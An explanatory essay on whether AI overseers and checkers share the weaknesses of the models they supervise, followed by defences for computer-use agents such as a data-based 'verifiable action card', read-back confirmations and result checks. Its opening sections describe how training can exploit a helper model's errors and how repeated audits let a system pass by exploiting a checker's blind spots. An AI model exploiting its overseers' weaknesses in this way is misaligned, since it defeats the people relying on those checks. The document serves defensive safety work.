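### Do AI overseers inherit the weaknesses of the models they check?

Most plans for making an advanced AI system safe rely on helper models that train or check it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that these helpers will have weaknesses the main system may exploit, because no machine learning system solving a non-trivial problem had by then withstood a well-resourced attack.

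Skill alone doesn't seem to remove such weaknesses. KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person, lost 97 percent of its games against an opponent trained to beat it. Training that opponent took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

According to the essay, the risk depends largely on how developers use the helper. It is high when the helper's verdicts serve as the reward in training, because training then searches for whatever the helper wrongly approves. It is lower when the helper only audits the finished system. But if developers adjust the system and repeat the audit after each failure, the system gets several chances to pass by exploiting a weakness in the helper.

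This can happen with perception even without hostile intent. If a checker misreads an invoice as 1,280 euros and its verdict is the agent's reward, the agent learns to pay 1,280. A developer who keeps adjusting an agent until the checker stops flagging errors has a similar problem, because the adjustments remove the errors the checker detects and leave the others. The agent improves, but the checker shares a growing proportion of the agent's remaining errors, so fewer flags don't necessarily mean that few errors remain.

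One reply is that a helper doesn't need to be reliable on every possible input, only on what the main system currently does. If people keep correcting the helper during training, they can repair each weakness as it appears, and poor robustness mainly means that they have to give more feedback. But people may not provide corrections fast enough. They also have to notice a perceptual error before they can correct it. They can spot a misread invoice by comparing the figures, but they can't spot an error caused by a cue they can't see.

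Another reply is that models will become robust as they improve. FAR.AI's essay treats this as possible, but its subjective estimates give only a 20 percent chance that anyone will solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45 percent chance that the solution comes afterwards, and a 35 percent chance that it never comes. The attacks described earlier succeeded against six commercial models in 2026, so the problem still existed then.

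The essay favours safety methods that keep working when some of the models in them fail. For a computer-use agent, that is a reason to include checks that don't involve a model looking at the screen.

### Reading the program instead of the screen

When an agent fills in a payment form, the recipient and the amount exist as data in the browser as well as pixels on the screen. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, describe a check that uses this data:

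1. Before the agent submits a form, a program reads the destination, recipient, amount and any attached file directly from it. The program ignores the button's label and the agent's own description.
2. It compares the recipient and amount with the user's instruction and marks the action as higher risk if either is missing from it.
3. It shows the details on a card in the browser's own interface, which the web page can't alter. "Deny" is the default choice.
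4. If the user approves, the program compares the outgoing request with the approved details. If the recipient or amount has changed, it cancels the action and asks again.

The last step deals with a page that changes after the check, one of the three causes of a visual confused deputy.

If the agent has misread the invoice, the card will show the 1,280 euros the agent is about to pay, regardless of the agent's reasoning. If the user wrote "pay the 1,250 euros I owe", the program can flag the payment because 1,280 isn't in the instruction. But if the user wrote "pay this invoice", the program will flag any amount, and the user has to open the invoice to find out whether the agent read it correctly.

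Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 13 kinds of attack and 11 legitimate tasks. Without any confirmation, 78 percent of the attacks succeeded. Ordinary confirmations, which described the action using the button's label, reduced this to 72 percent, and the card reduced it to zero. The agents completed about the same share of the legitimate tasks with the card (78 percent) as without it (80 percent).

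However, no people took part. A fixed rule stood in for the user and rejected every action that the card marked as higher risk. The card gave the right warning in every attack, but the experiment didn't test whether people would act on it. The card also didn't block any legitimate task, but those tasks had no outside recipient or used details that the user had supplied. With instructions like "pay this invoice", the same rule would reject correct payments too.

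The check could miss a field with an unusual name, because it recognizes fields by names such as "iban" or "total" and by the format of their contents. It also relies on the website doing what the form data indicates. Finally, it needs software that exposes its data, so it wouldn't work for an agent that controls a remote computer through a video image.

### Repeating the details back to the user

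A simpler version of the card repeats the recipient and amount to the user by text or voice before a payment. The software should take these from the form, not from the agent, or a typing error could go unnoticed. The method relies on the user to know the right amount and be attentive, and someone who expects to pay "about 1,250" may not question 1,280.

A stricter version would ask the user to type the amount from the invoice before seeing the agent's figure, and a program would then compare the two. This prevents the user from just agreeing with the agent, but the extra work is probably worthwhile only for large payments. The check also assumes that the user reads the invoice correctly. If the agent included a 30-euro handling fee in pale grey print that the user overlooked, the program would flag a correct payment. The flag would still be useful because it gives the user a reason to look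 again.

### Checking the result

A program can also check what the agent achieved, as the OSWorld benchmarks do. This can catch errors that a check on clicks would miss. If an agent misreads a notification switch as already off, it doesn't click anything, so Liu's guardrail has no click to check, but a program that reads the setting will detect that it is still on.

An independent check requires someone to specify the right result, which can be difficult. A benchmark's designers know it in advance, but with an invoice, the right amount is what is in doubt. Sometimes another record, such as the purchase order, can settle it. Arithmetic can also help, since an invoice that lists a net price of 1,000 euros and 25 percent tax has to total 1,250 euros.

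A check like this depends on the other record being correct and on how the program gets the numbers. If a vision-language model reads them from the same blurred image, the check is no longer independent of perception. If the program takes them from a PDF's text layer, they may differ from the printed page. Discovering a wrong payment afterwards doesn't bring the money back, so for actions that can't be undone, the comparison has to come first, or the payment has to wait in a queue until the check is complete.

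### Asking before consequential actions

Many agents ask for confirmation before they send something, make a payment or delete something. This helps only if the system recognizes such an action. An agent that decides for itself when to ask may misread "Send" as "Save draft" and click it without asking.

Irshad and colleagues avoid this by having a program check the structure of the page and ask for confirmation when a click or keystroke would submit a form or use a shortcut for sending a message. These rules rely on pages being built in the usual way, so they would probably miss a clickable picture that sends data through a script. Broader rules would miss less but interrupt the user more often, and people stop reading warnings that appear all the time. The existing rules already led to almost one confirmation request per legitimate task.

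None of this applies when an agent only reads. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that their card can't stop an agent from summarizing a page incorrectly. An agent that wrongly tells its user the invoice is for 1,280 euros submits no form and changes no setting. If the user then pays that amount by hand, the mistake won't trigger any check on the agent's actions.
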